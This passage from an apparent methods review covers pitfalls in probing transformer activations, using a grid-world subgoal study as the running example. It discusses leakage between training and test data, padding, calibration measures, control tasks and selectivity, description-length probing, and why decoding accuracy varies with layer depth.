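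Activations can also retain traces of the previous state after a switch. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) steered a language model along one of eight directions in its activations as it wrote ordinary text. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text and averaged its activations for each of the eight states. The averages formed a ring in the correct order, but traces of the previous state could have produced part of that pattern, because the previous state was always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch, the ring was no longer visible in the two main directions of variation, and finding it took a more targeted search.

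The table of subgoals in the grid world creates a similar risk, since each subgoal can follow only two of the others. A probe may score above 25% on a new subgoal just by detecting traces of the previous one. Scoring the first subgoal of each episode separately avoids this, because no subgoal comes before it.

### Splitting by episode

An experimenter has to test the probe on data it did not train on, and should put each episode entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Neighbouring steps in an episode share a layout, nearly all of their history, and usually a subgoal, so their activations may be almost identical. If step 11 is in the training set and step 12 is in the test set, the probe can get step 12 right by recognising the episode.

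Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, where they trained transformers on number sequences. In their simplest task, a fixed rule computes each number from the two before it. Any two neighbouring numbers therefore determine the rest of the sequence, so a test sequence that shares such a pair with a training sequence also shares everything after it. The researchers made sure that no such pair appeared in both the training and test sets.

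Leakage between the training and test sets can lower a probe's score as well as raise it. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) trained probes to detect whether a text conflicts with what a language model has memorised. The examples came in nearly identical pairs with opposite labels. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe gave the test example its partner's label, which was wrong. Accuracy at one layer was 24%, far below chance, and rose to 56% when Yen kept both members of each pair in the same set.

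Which examples to keep in the same split depends on what the probe is meant to generalise over. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, probed language models to predict whether their answers to mathematics problems would be correct. They split the data by problem because attempts at the same problem share its difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) splits its data into groups of whole tasks for the same reason.

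In the grid world, all 16 tasks should appear in both the training and test sets, in different episodes. Suppose the experimenter instead splits by task and reserves the task 0-1-4-5-0-1 for testing. Every training episode that starts with 0–1 and 4–5 then continues with 2–3. If the activations still show the first two subgoals, the probe may learn to predict 2–3 after them, and would then be wrong on every test episode.

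Kobayashi and colleagues do not specify a held-out set in their description of the probe. Overfitting is unlikely to explain much of their result, because the probe has only 1,024 weights and was fitted to millions of records. A replication with fewer records would be more prone to overfitting, but it could test the probe on new episodes with new layouts, which the demonstrator can easily produce.

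Any choice that depends on probe performance also needs its own data. An experimenter who tries several weight penalties, or picks the best of seven layers, and then reports the winner's test score has used the test set for training. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* avoids this by splitting each training set again to choose the penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues report results for every layer, so they don't have to choose one.

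### Padding

Episodes vary in length, but software processes them in rectangular batches, so it pads the shorter ones with empty steps. Because these steps have no subgoal, both the loss and the score must exclude them. Subhnil and colleagues, whose reasoning traces also vary in length, compute the loss over valid steps only.

Including padding in the accuracy score can make a probe look accurate even if it has learned nothing about subgoals. If the average episode has 28 steps and the software extends every record to 100, then 72% of all positions are padding. Many programs would label these positions 0, which might also be the code for subgoal 0–1. A probe that detected padding and guessed at random elsewhere would score 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.25, or 79%.

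Even with correct masking, a plain average over steps gives long episodes more weight than short ones. Long episodes have layouts with longer legs, so they may have more steps on which the subgoal is already clear. Averaging within each episode first, then across episodes, weights every episode equally. The two averages measure different things, so experimenters should report which one they used.

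### Accuracy, log loss and calibration

Accuracy counts how often the subgoal with the highest probability is the true one. It is easy to understand but ignores the probabilities themselves, which matter if the aim is to read a belief. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for language models that estimate their own uncertainty, reports three other measures beside accuracy:

- Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is the cross-entropy averaged over predictions.
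- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true label and 0 for the others.
- Expected calibration error groups predictions by their confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size.

Suppose the evidence leaves two candidates, with true probabilities of 60% and 40%. Three probes that all favour the likelier one would get these scores, with the Brier score summed over labels:

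| Probe's output | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 51% / 49% | 60% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 99% / 1% | 60% | 1.85 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

Unlike accuracy, log loss and the Brier score can distinguish the correct belief from a wildly overconfident one, and both are lowest on average when the probe's output equals the true probabilities. Calibration error alone is not enough, because a probe that gives all four subgoals 25% at every step is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing.

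These measures also need base rates. A probe that gives equal probability to four subgoals has a log loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and one that gives equal probability to two has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For a probe with two labels, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives a chance Brier score of 0.25, but that formula counts only one label. Summing over both, as in the table above, doubles the score to 0.5. Scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula.

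The choice of measure can also affect which layer looks best. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the layer for its truth probes by log loss after calibration rather than by accuracy. This makes sense for subgoals because a layer that represents uncertainty correctly might have the same accuracy as one that does not.

Softmax outputs may not be accurate probabilities on new data, so researchers usually adjust them using a separate set of examples. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reserves 20% of its data, fits the adjustment on half of that and measures calibration error on the other half. It compares the raw scores with two adjustments: Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which allows any curve that never decreases. Subhnil and colleagues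 use temperature scaling, a simpler method that divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax.

A probe can be well calibrated overall and still make large errors on particular kinds of case. The probes of Subhnil and colleagues were well calibrated at the final step even before any adjustment. Yet with the larger of their two language models, the probe gave 81% of the wrong answers in which one step had ruined an otherwise recoverable solution at least a 50% chance of being correct. The figure was 47% for wrong answers that the model could have corrected by trying again. These errors had little effect on overall calibration because wrong answers were a minority of the data. A subgoal probe could similarly be too confident just after each switch and too cautious later on, and still look calibrated over whole episodes. Calibration is therefore worth measuring separately for early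 and late steps of each subgoal.

### Training on labels or on exact beliefs

Kobayashi and colleagues call the probe's output a belief distribution. Each training label names one subgoal with certainty, even on steps where no observer could know it, but cross-entropy training still pushes the output towards the true probability of each subgoal given the activations. For example, if the same evidence precedes subgoal 0–1 in half of the episodes and 6–7 in the other half, the probe minimises its loss by giving each of them 50%.

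That probability can differ from the ideal observer's belief, which depends on the whole history. The two match only if the activations retain all the evidence about the subgoal. Even then, a linear probe can output the matching probability only if the activations encode that evidence in a suitable form. Subhnil and colleagues make the same point about their own probe, which they train by labeling each step of a solution with the solution's final outcome.

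The alternative is to fit a regression to the ideal observer's exact beliefs by least squares, as Shai and colleagues did. These beliefs already include the uncertainty about the subgoal, so the regression needs fewer records because it does not have to average out the randomness of individual labels. But the experimenter must know exactly how the data were generated. This is possible in the grid world, where the demonstrator's policy and the task list are both known, but rarely with human text.

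The two methods also test different hypotheses about how the model stores a belief. The regression fits well if the probabilities are a linear function of the activations, and the softmax probe fits well if the log odds are. For two subgoals, probabilities of 50%, 90% and 99% correspond to log odds of 0, 2.2 and 4.6, so the step from 90% to 99% is the smaller one in probability but the larger one in log odds. A network might plausibly use either format, and log odds have the advantage that independent pieces of evidence add up under Bayes' rule. Both methods must fit poorly before the result is evidence that the belief is missing.

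A softmax probe always produces valid probabilities, while ordinary regression with a constant term produces numbers that add up to 1, because the targets do, but may be negative or greater than 1. A third option is to train a softmax probe with the exact beliefs as targets. On average, it has the same best solution as the classifier, with less noise in training.

For the text experiment, Jerpelea used regression to predict the beliefs of an ideal observer that knew how the hidden state changed and what the steered language model would write in each state. Jerpelea fitted the regression on 4,000 documents that the transformer had not seen in training, and tested it on another 1,000. The best layer accounted for 49% of the variance in the ideal beliefs. The state with the highest predicted value was the true one 57.7% of the time.

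Guessing among eight states would be right 12.5% of the time, but even the ideal observer was right only 76.2% of the time. Some of the regression's errors were therefore unavoidable for anyone reading the same text. An experimenter with only definite labels could not tell these errors from failures of the model or the probe. Computing the ideal observer's accuracy is useful even when a probe trains on labels, because the probe's score can then be compared with an upper limit as well as the base rate.

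## Checking that the model, not the probe, infers the subgoal

A probe is a small model trained on the true subgoals. When it scores well, the base model may have inferred the subgoal, or the probe may have worked it out from other information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input. If the grid-world activations held the layout and the agent's past positions, a large probe network could reconstruct the route and identify the subgoal, even if the base model had never done so. A probe can also score well by learning which labels are common and ignoring the activations.

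Researchers test for these possibilities by repeating the experiment with one thing changed:

| Control | What it helps rule out | Alarming result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the raw observation | The input gives the subgoal away | About as accurate as the probe on activations |
| Probe an untrained network | The architecture is enough, without training | About as accurate as the probe on the trained network |
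| Shuffle the labels | Leaked data, scoring errors, label frequencies | Accuracy above the base rate, or close to the real probe's |
| Use a control task | The probe can memorise arbitrary labels | Control accuracy close to real accuracy |

### Probing the raw input

The simplest control trains the same kind of probe on the observation itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score that simple inputs allow the floor, and the best score possible from the full input the ceiling. The gap between them is the headroom, and the useful measure is how much of it a probe recovers:

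share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to the Othello probes. A classifier that was given the player who placed each disc, but did not compute which discs had flipped, was right 80% of the time. The linear probe for "black" and "white" had scored only 74%, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model represents the flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99% against a floor of 81%, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy.

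Other published results look weaker by this standard. Probes predicted a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that only counted short snippets of the conversation's text scored 92% to 98%. The role-played conversations contained such strong clues that we can't tell from the probes' accuracy whether the model represents the user's attributes.

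The ceiling also matters when interpreting a probe's R², because a lower score can reflect a lower ceiling rather than a worse representation. In a statistical task of Garg's, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data, but the ceiling fell too, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe captured 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it.

In the grid world, the current observation alone gives some information about the subgoal. A linear probe can't work out which colour the agent is near, because that depends on the agent's cell and the colour's cell in combination, and a weighted sum treats them separately. But the probe can use the positions of the colours. A colour in a corner is 6.1 moves from the other cells on average, compared with 3.5 for one in the centre. Subgoals with remote colours therefore take longer and account for more of the steps. By a rough calculation,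 always guessing the subgoal with the most remote colours would be right about 29% of the time, compared with 25% for a blind guess.

### Probing an untrained network

Random weights can help a probe, as Alain and Bengio found with images. In an untrained transformer, attention still mixes earlier steps into the current one, and the feed-forward layers combine their inputs in many ways, some of which may happen to help the probe.

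Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers, for each word's part of speech. A linear probe was 96.6% accurate on the second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word embeddings. From accuracy alone, one would conclude that the second layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech from training.

Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, who found that trained networks had a much clearer advantage over random networks when the probe had fewer training examples. With millions of records, as in the grid world, a probe can exploit even a random network's awkward features, so an experimenter should also compare the two networks using small training sets for the probe.

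### Shuffling the labels

The shuffled-label control keeps the activations, reassigns the labels at random and trains a new probe. The labels are then unrelated to the activations, so accuracy on new episodes should fall to the base rate. A higher score suggests leaked data or a scoring error. For instance, if the score wrongly included padding, shuffling the labels of the real steps would leave it inflated.

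A complete shuffle also removes patterns that the experimenter may want to keep in the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses this problem in probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a language model's reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes outscored this second control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

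For subgoals, the equivalent is to swap labels between episodes at the same time step. This matters little for the 16 training tasks, because all four subgoals are equally common in each position. But every recording of the longer reserved task starts with subgoals 0–1 and continues with 2–3, so the step number alone would predict the subgoal quite well. Swapping labels within time steps would show how much of the probe's accuracy came from the step number.

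### Control tasks and selectivity

No probe can learn shuffled labels well enough to predict them on new data, so shuffling does not reveal how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks for this purpose. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

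selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points, while a nonlinear probe with 1,000 hidden units had a selectivity of 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The nonlinear probe was barely more accurate on real tags but far better at memorising random ones, so its accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about the activations.

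Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Activations | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer have the highest accuracy, but those on the second have the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes partly rely on recognising the word, which is harder from the second layer. Accuracy there is still high, so the probe must rely more on something the trained network computes.

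High selectivity is weaker evidence that the activations encode the property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests. Even the untrained network in the table has a selectivity of 20.6.

Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model and found it 74.48% accurate on a control task with random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that all control accuracy comes from the probe, because the activations may already contain what the control task needs.

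This problem is extreme in the grid world. Suppose a control task gives each of the 49 cells a random subgoal label, and the probe must output the label of the agent's cell. The observation lists that cell explicitly, so even a linear probe could score nearly 100%. A subgoal probe with 50% accuracy would then have a selectivity of about −50 points, but only because the agent's position is so easy to read. A fairer control would give a random label to each combination of the agent's cell and one colour's cell. There are 49 × 49 = 2,401 combinations, and recognising one requires relating the agent to a colour, as recognising a subgoal does.

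### Six false positives on a task with few labels

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a selectivity check in a study of function vectors, which are directions that researchers compute from prompts demonstrating a task. Adding a function vector to the residual stream can make a language model perform that task. Nadaf wanted to know whether the correct answer could also be decoded from the activations without this steering.

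He trained nonlinear probes on six models and twelve tasks, and counted a prediction as correct if the answer was among the probe's ten highest-ranked tokens. He also trained an identical control probe on randomly reassigned answers. The real probe counted as a success if it scored at least 0.10 and beat the control by at least 0.05.

On the task of naming an object's colour, the real probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88, but the controls scored between 0.88 and 0.99. The control beat the real probe on every model, so all six apparent successes failed the check. The task had only about eight colours and the probe was allowed ten guesses, so it could list the common colours without using any information about the object. By contrast, when one model had to give the first letter of a word, the real probe scored 0.91 and the control only 0.35.

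Nadaf tested the probes on objects that were not in the training data, so the control probe could not have memorised their random labels. His control therefore worked more like shuffled labels than like the word-tagging task of Hewitt and Liang, and mainly detected label frequencies. His conclusion that none of his decoders could recover any information specific to the object goes too far, because the controls scored so high that even an excellent probe could not have beaten them by much. Counting only the top guess would have been a better test.

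In the grid world, scoring a probe on its top two guesses would raise chance accuracy from 25% to 50%. Worse, after the first switch, a probe that detected only the previous subgoal could get a perfect score by guessing the two subgoals that can follow it.

### How powerful should a probe be?

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were generally the most selective. Nonlinear probes became more selective with fewer hidden units. Reducing the number from 1,000 to ten raised selectivity on parts of speech from 4.5 to 16.6 and hardly changed accuracy. But simple probes can miss information. In finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a nonlinear probe was 92.3% accurate and a simpler one 89.0%.

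Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. They define the aim of probing as measuring the mutual information between the label T and the activations R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't be lower than H(T | R), so H(T) minus that cross-entropy is a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the label. A probe with lower expected cross-entropy gives a tighter bound, whatever the probe's size. From this point of view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the activations encoding the answer.

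By the data processing inequality, activations can't contain more information about the label than the input does, and they contain exactly as much if every input produces different activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language, not of the network. In the grid world, it would measure how clearly the demonstrator's behaviour reveals its subgoal. The probe could get the same score on a trained and an untrained network, provided both preserved the whole history.

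Comparisons with layer 0 are an exception, because attention has not yet added information from earlier steps to the probed position. A rise in accuracy after layer 0 can therefore reflect new information at that position as well as easier extraction.

Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. The best solution to the word-tagging control is a lookup table, so probes that memorise poorly score higher on selectivity, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They prefer to compare the activations with a simplified version, such as the word's identity without its context. For parts of speech, a multilingual version of the language model BERT gave more information than simple word vectors in only five of eleven languages. The estimated gain was negative in some languages, which is impossible in theory and happened because the probes were imperfect.

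They accept that activations can differ in how easily a probe can extract information, and call for a rigorous definition of this ease. For subgoals, ease of extraction is the more useful question, because a successful linear probe shows that the subgoal is in a form that later layers could use directly. A nonlinear probe can show that the information is present in another form, but it needs stricter controls. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) note in *Model Internals Speak Volumes* that there is still no consensus in this dispute, and they report results from both kinds of probe for language-model agents.

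### Measuring the effort of extraction

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure ease of extraction without limiting the probe's size. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

In one version of the method, Alice sends the first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both of them then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total length is:

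L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | activations)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by a probe trained on the first i blocks. With four subgoals, each label in the first block takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits to send. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it from a few examples, and the labels in later blocks take fewer bits. A large probe can still memorise arbitrary labels, but it needs many examples, and Alice has to send the labels for those examples at full length.

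On ELMo's embedding layer, Voita and Titov's nonlinear probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the description length, the amount of data needed to send the tags, was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech experiment, probes on the first layer were 97.8% accurate for the trained network and 95.7% for the untrained one, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

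A subgoal experiment could use this method with almost no extra work. If the probe trains on new records at every step, the description length is the sum of its losses on each batch, measured before it trains on that batch. The comparison would be most informative over the first few thousand records, before a slow learner catches up.

### Applying the controls to the grid world

The probe used by Kobayashi and colleagues is linear and takes input from a single time step, so it has little capacity to infer the subgoal by itself. Its accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% around the middle of the network. Since the same kind of probe was used on both, the improvement must come from what the base model computed in between. The 30% accuracy in the early layers may not reflect the agent's behaviour, since guessing from the positions of the colours would be right about 29%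 of the time.

Layer 0 is close to a raw-observation control, but its probe takes a learned embedding of the observation as input. A probe on the 637 raw values would show whether the embedding had lost anything useful. The early checkpoints are a weaker substitute for an untrained network, because the model had processed about 16 million records by the first one, after 16,000 training steps. Probing the same architecture with random weights would show how much of the 50% needed any training.

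The study reports no shuffled-label test or control task for the probe. Shuffled labels would mostly catch scoring errors, since overfitting is unlikely here. A control task would add little for such a small probe, but would be essential with a nonlinear probe.

The most important missing comparison is with a baseline that uses the agent's history, such as the rule based on the last colour visited, which is 71% accurate. The best probes fall well below this, like the "black" and "white" probe in Othello. The base model may infer subgoals from the agent's movements, but a partial memory of the last colour could also produce the probes' accuracy.

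An experimenter could separate these explanations by scoring only the steps before the agent reaches the first colour of its current subgoal. On those steps, the last colour visited reveals at most the previous subgoal, and the rule's accuracy drops to about 42%. *Conditional probing* (2021) provides another method, which measures what a layer adds to a chosen baseline. The experimenter would train one probe on the current observation and the last colour visited, with zeros in place of the activations, and a second probe with the real activations instead of the zeros. If the second probe had a lower loss on new episodes, the layer would be adding information that the baseline lacks, such as evidence from the agent's direction of travel.

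## How decoding accuracy changes with layer depth

In the grid-world experiment of Kobayashi and colleagues, probe accuracy jumps from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the six-layer base models. In models trained for more than 100,000 steps (the last two of the five checkpoints, at 128,000 and 256,000 steps), accuracy then falls at layer 6, whose vector feeds the output step. The researchers do not report the size of this fall.

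### Three descriptions of one profile

The paper describes the profile in three places, and the descriptions do not obviously agree:

| Description | Measure | Base-model checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding improves with depth and peaks close to the final embedding | Likelihood | Not stated |
| Decoding improves until layer 4 and stays strong up to layer 6 | "Decoding performance" | Not stated |
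| Decoding jumps mid-model, then gets worse at layer 6 after long training | Accuracy | All five |

The first two descriptions refer to the same figure and are consistent if most of the improvement comes by layer 4, with a little more after it. The late fall is harder to reconcile with them, but a difference in measure could explain it, since likelihood, unlike accuracy, takes the probe's probabilities into account.

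A probe's accuracy and the average probability it assigns to the true subgoal can move in opposite directions from one layer to another. Suppose a probe at layer 4 assigns 40% to the true subgoal and 20% to each of the other three at both of two steps, so its accuracy is 100%. A probe at layer 6 assigns the true subgoal 90% at one step, but at the other it assigns the true subgoal 30% and a different subgoal 50%. Its accuracy is 50%, but its average probability for the true subgoal is 60% instead of 40%, and its log loss is 0.65 nats instead of 0.92.

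The checkpoint could also explain the difference. A base model trained for fewer than 100,000 steps would show no late fall, and Kobayashi and colleagues do not say which checkpoint the figure uses. However, their standard training length is 256,000 steps. If they used fully trained models, the difference must come from the measure or the size of the fall. A peak at layer 5 followed by a small drop would fit all three descriptions.

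Layer 4 already seems to contain most of what these probes can extract. The best layer among 4, 5 and 6 may depend on the measure and on how long the base model trained.

### From observation to belief to action

Layer 0 contains only the current observation, so the model has to compare it with earlier ones to learn anything from the agent's movement. Its loss conditions each prediction on observations alone, so it has to work out even the agent's last move by comparing two positions. It must then relate the move to the layout, because a step up is evidence for colour 4 only if colour 4 is above the agent. Finally, it has to combine evidence from several steps and recognise when the agent has finished one subgoal and started another.

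Each of these stages depends on the result of the one before, and a layer can attend only to what the layers below it have computed. The subgoal may therefore take several layers to become readable, which would explain why accuracy stays low at first and then jumps. Kobayashi and colleagues did not trace this computation, but studies of other transformers support parts of this explanation.

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) provides the clearest example. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 two-layer transformers, with about 4,000 parameters each, on groups of three symbols. One symbol stands for a cause with two possible values and the other two for its effects, and the three appear in random order. When the effects come first, the model must infer the cause from them. If each effect matches the cause 80% of the time, one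 effect gives odds of 4 to 1 for the matching value. A second effect that agrees raises the odds to 16 to 1, or a 94% probability, and one that disagrees brings them back to even.

Each symbol's embedding already encoded which variable the symbol stood for and that variable's value. An estimate of the cause appeared in the residual stream only after attention had combined the symbols. Changing the model's internal representations shifted its predictions as Bayes' rule requires.

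Agarwal and colleagues found a similar split in function between early and later layers when they disabled attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. One head in the first layer was uniquely important, while many later heads were partly redundant. They conclude that an early layer sets up the competing hypotheses, and later layers eliminate some of them and make the remaining probabilities more precise.

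After the model forms a belief about the subgoal, it still has to turn that belief into an action. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied this late stage in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network only at earlier positions had almost no effect on the computations at later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. Yet those late layers were as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. The paper concludes that the first half gathers and combines information, while the second half mainly refines the current prediction. In the grid world, the corresponding late step would turn "probably heading for colour 4" into "probably up".

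### Why accuracy might fall at the last layer

The grid-world study reports the late drop in accuracy but does not test any explanation for it. One plausible explanation extends Shai and colleagues' argument about Random-Random-XOR, that the final layer needs to represent only the next-step prediction. Attention in layer 6 can use the layer 5 vectors from earlier time steps, but only the output step uses the layer 6 vector. The layer 6 vector therefore needs to distinguish two subgoals only if they lead to different next-step predictions. Other distinctions may remain early in training, and longer training may remove them as the predictions improve.

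The best support comes from a language-model experiment in *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026). In an ordinary 12-layer transformer, a linear probe for the previous token had a loss of 2.16 nats at layer 10 and 3.98 at layer 12, so this information became much harder to extract just as the model was forming its prediction. Kim also trained models with separate stacks of layers for storing context and for predicting. In one such model, the loss was only 2.03 at the top of the context stack, while in the prediction stack, it rose from 3.44 at layer 4 to 4.45 at layer 12.

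Kim also tested an older design, in which no other part of the model uses the top layer of the context stream. The previous token remained easy to read there too, so information can persist even when the rest of the model doesn't use it. It seems to disappear when the same vector also has to produce a prediction, which fits the proposed explanation. Still, the previous token is a simple fact about the input, and a subgoal might behave differently.

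Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that the drop in probe accuracy from the best layer to the final layer grows with training, as in the grid world. They gave language models lists of "name: task" pairs, added distracting text, and asked for the task paired with one of the names. In Pythia-1.4B, the drop grew at every checkpoint, reaching about 32 percentage points. Accuracy at the final layer was then about 38%, compared with 17% for guessing among the six tasks on the list.

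This parallel is weaker than it looks, because the correct task is the token the model should output next, so a correct output needs that distinction. But the model was right only about 32% of the time at the last checkpoint, and its final layer may mostly reflect the answer it is about to give, right or wrong. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the gap doesn't show that information disappears at the final layer.

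Information can also change form without disappearing. In the grid world, "up" points to colour 4 in one layout and colour 2 in another. Even if the layout and a forecast of "up" together determine the subgoal, a linear probe can't combine them. Accuracy could therefore fall at layer 6 because the model has converted the subgoal into a direction such as "up".

Some of the fall in accuracy might come from the probe. Kobayashi and colleagues used the same training schedule for the probes at every layer. This schedule may suit the layer 6 probe less well than the others if residual stream vectors grow rapidly with depth, as Csordás and colleagues found in Llama. To check, an experimenter could rescale every entry of the vectors to the same mean and variance, as Dimofte and colleagues do, and train each probe until its loss stops improving.

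A further test could distinguish translation of the subgoal from its loss. The experimenter would train a nonlinear probe on layer 6, with appropriate controls, and score it separately on time steps where the remaining candidate subgoals call for different moves and on those where they call for the same move. When the moves differ, the probe could recover the subgoal from the forecast and the layout. When the moves are the same, it would fail if training has removed the distinction between the subgoals. Comparing the 64,000-step and 256,000-step checkpoints would then show whether longer training causes the loss.

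Longer training generally made the base models easier to steer towards subgoals from the middle layers, so the fall, whatever its cause, doesn't mean that long training damages the model's representation of subgoals as a whole.

### Depth profiles in other models

Decoding accuracy often peaks in the middle layers of language models. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 text tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, and the average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%. The middle layers changed most during training, and the earliest ones settled quickly.

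Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to autoregressive training. Accuracy rose to the last layer in four image models with other training objectives, but peaked in the middle of a fifth, which learned to predict the next patch of an image. But in more than 144,000 probe evaluations for *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy can also peak before the last layer in image models without autoregressive training, especially on pictures unlike their training data. When they trained the models further on the task that the probe tests, accuracy rose steadily to the last layer.

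How accuracy changes with depth therefore seems to depend on how closely the probe's label matches the model's training target, as well as on the training method. This also fits the steady improvement across layers in Alain and Bengio's image classifiers, where the probes used the same labels as the networks. A subgoal is closely related to the next action but not identical to it, so one might expect accuracy in the grid world to fall in the later layers but not collapse completely.

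The size of the fall varies widely between studies. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports that the accuracy of probes on six language models starts at chance, peaks between 21% and 52% of the way through the network, and then drops by 7 to 12 percentage points. The fall is smaller in *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), which studies models that solve grid puzzles. The early layers group puzzles mainly by grid layout. The action a puzzle calls for becomes easier to distinguish with depth, rising from 61.6% at layer 0 to 73.4% at layer 39, and then falls to 70.5% at the last layer. This pattern resembles the grid-world account, in which early layers represent what is visible and later layers represent what the agent is doing.

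In other studies, accuracy barely falls in the later layers. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses probes to predict how many more tokens a language model will write. The probes' error drops through the middle of the network and then levels off. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) probes three models for three concepts and finds that results change little from three-eighths of the depth onward.

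### Choosing a layer

A layer slightly past the middle is a reasonable first guess. Odonnat and colleagues found that the best layer in nine language models was 50% to 70% of the way through, and suggest 60%. Their formula gives layer 4 for the grid-world model, where the improvement levels off in Kobayashi and colleagues' second description. Relative depth also seems to be the right scale for comparing models of different sizes. When Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps between a shallow and a deep language model, layers at the same relative depth matched best.

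Choosing a layer at 60% depth is not reliable enough to replace probing every layer. Moving from the last layer to 60% depth in the residual stream improved accuracy by only about 0.5 percentage points on average, and reduced it in one of the nine models. Odonnat and colleagues gained 2.4 points by probing a different vector at the same depth, the rescaled one that enters the layer's feed-forward part. An experimenter who finds little in the residual stream could try that vector.

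Training a probe at every layer of a small model is easy, but choosing the best layer requires separate validation data, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. If the probes at all seven layers have a true accuracy of 50%, and each measured score has an independent random error of about one percentage point, the highest score will average about 51.4%. Scores measured on the same test episodes usually have correlated errors, which makes this overestimate smaller.

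*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measures the bias that comes from choosing a layer by its test accuracy. It divides the data into three groups, chooses the layer on two, scores it on the third, and repeats this for each group. Reporting the highest score instead would have exaggerated accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) does the same with three random seeds. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sweeps all 32 layers using only training data, so the choice cannot bias the evaluation. Ravulapalli and Chadha discarded one of their earlier plots because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy.

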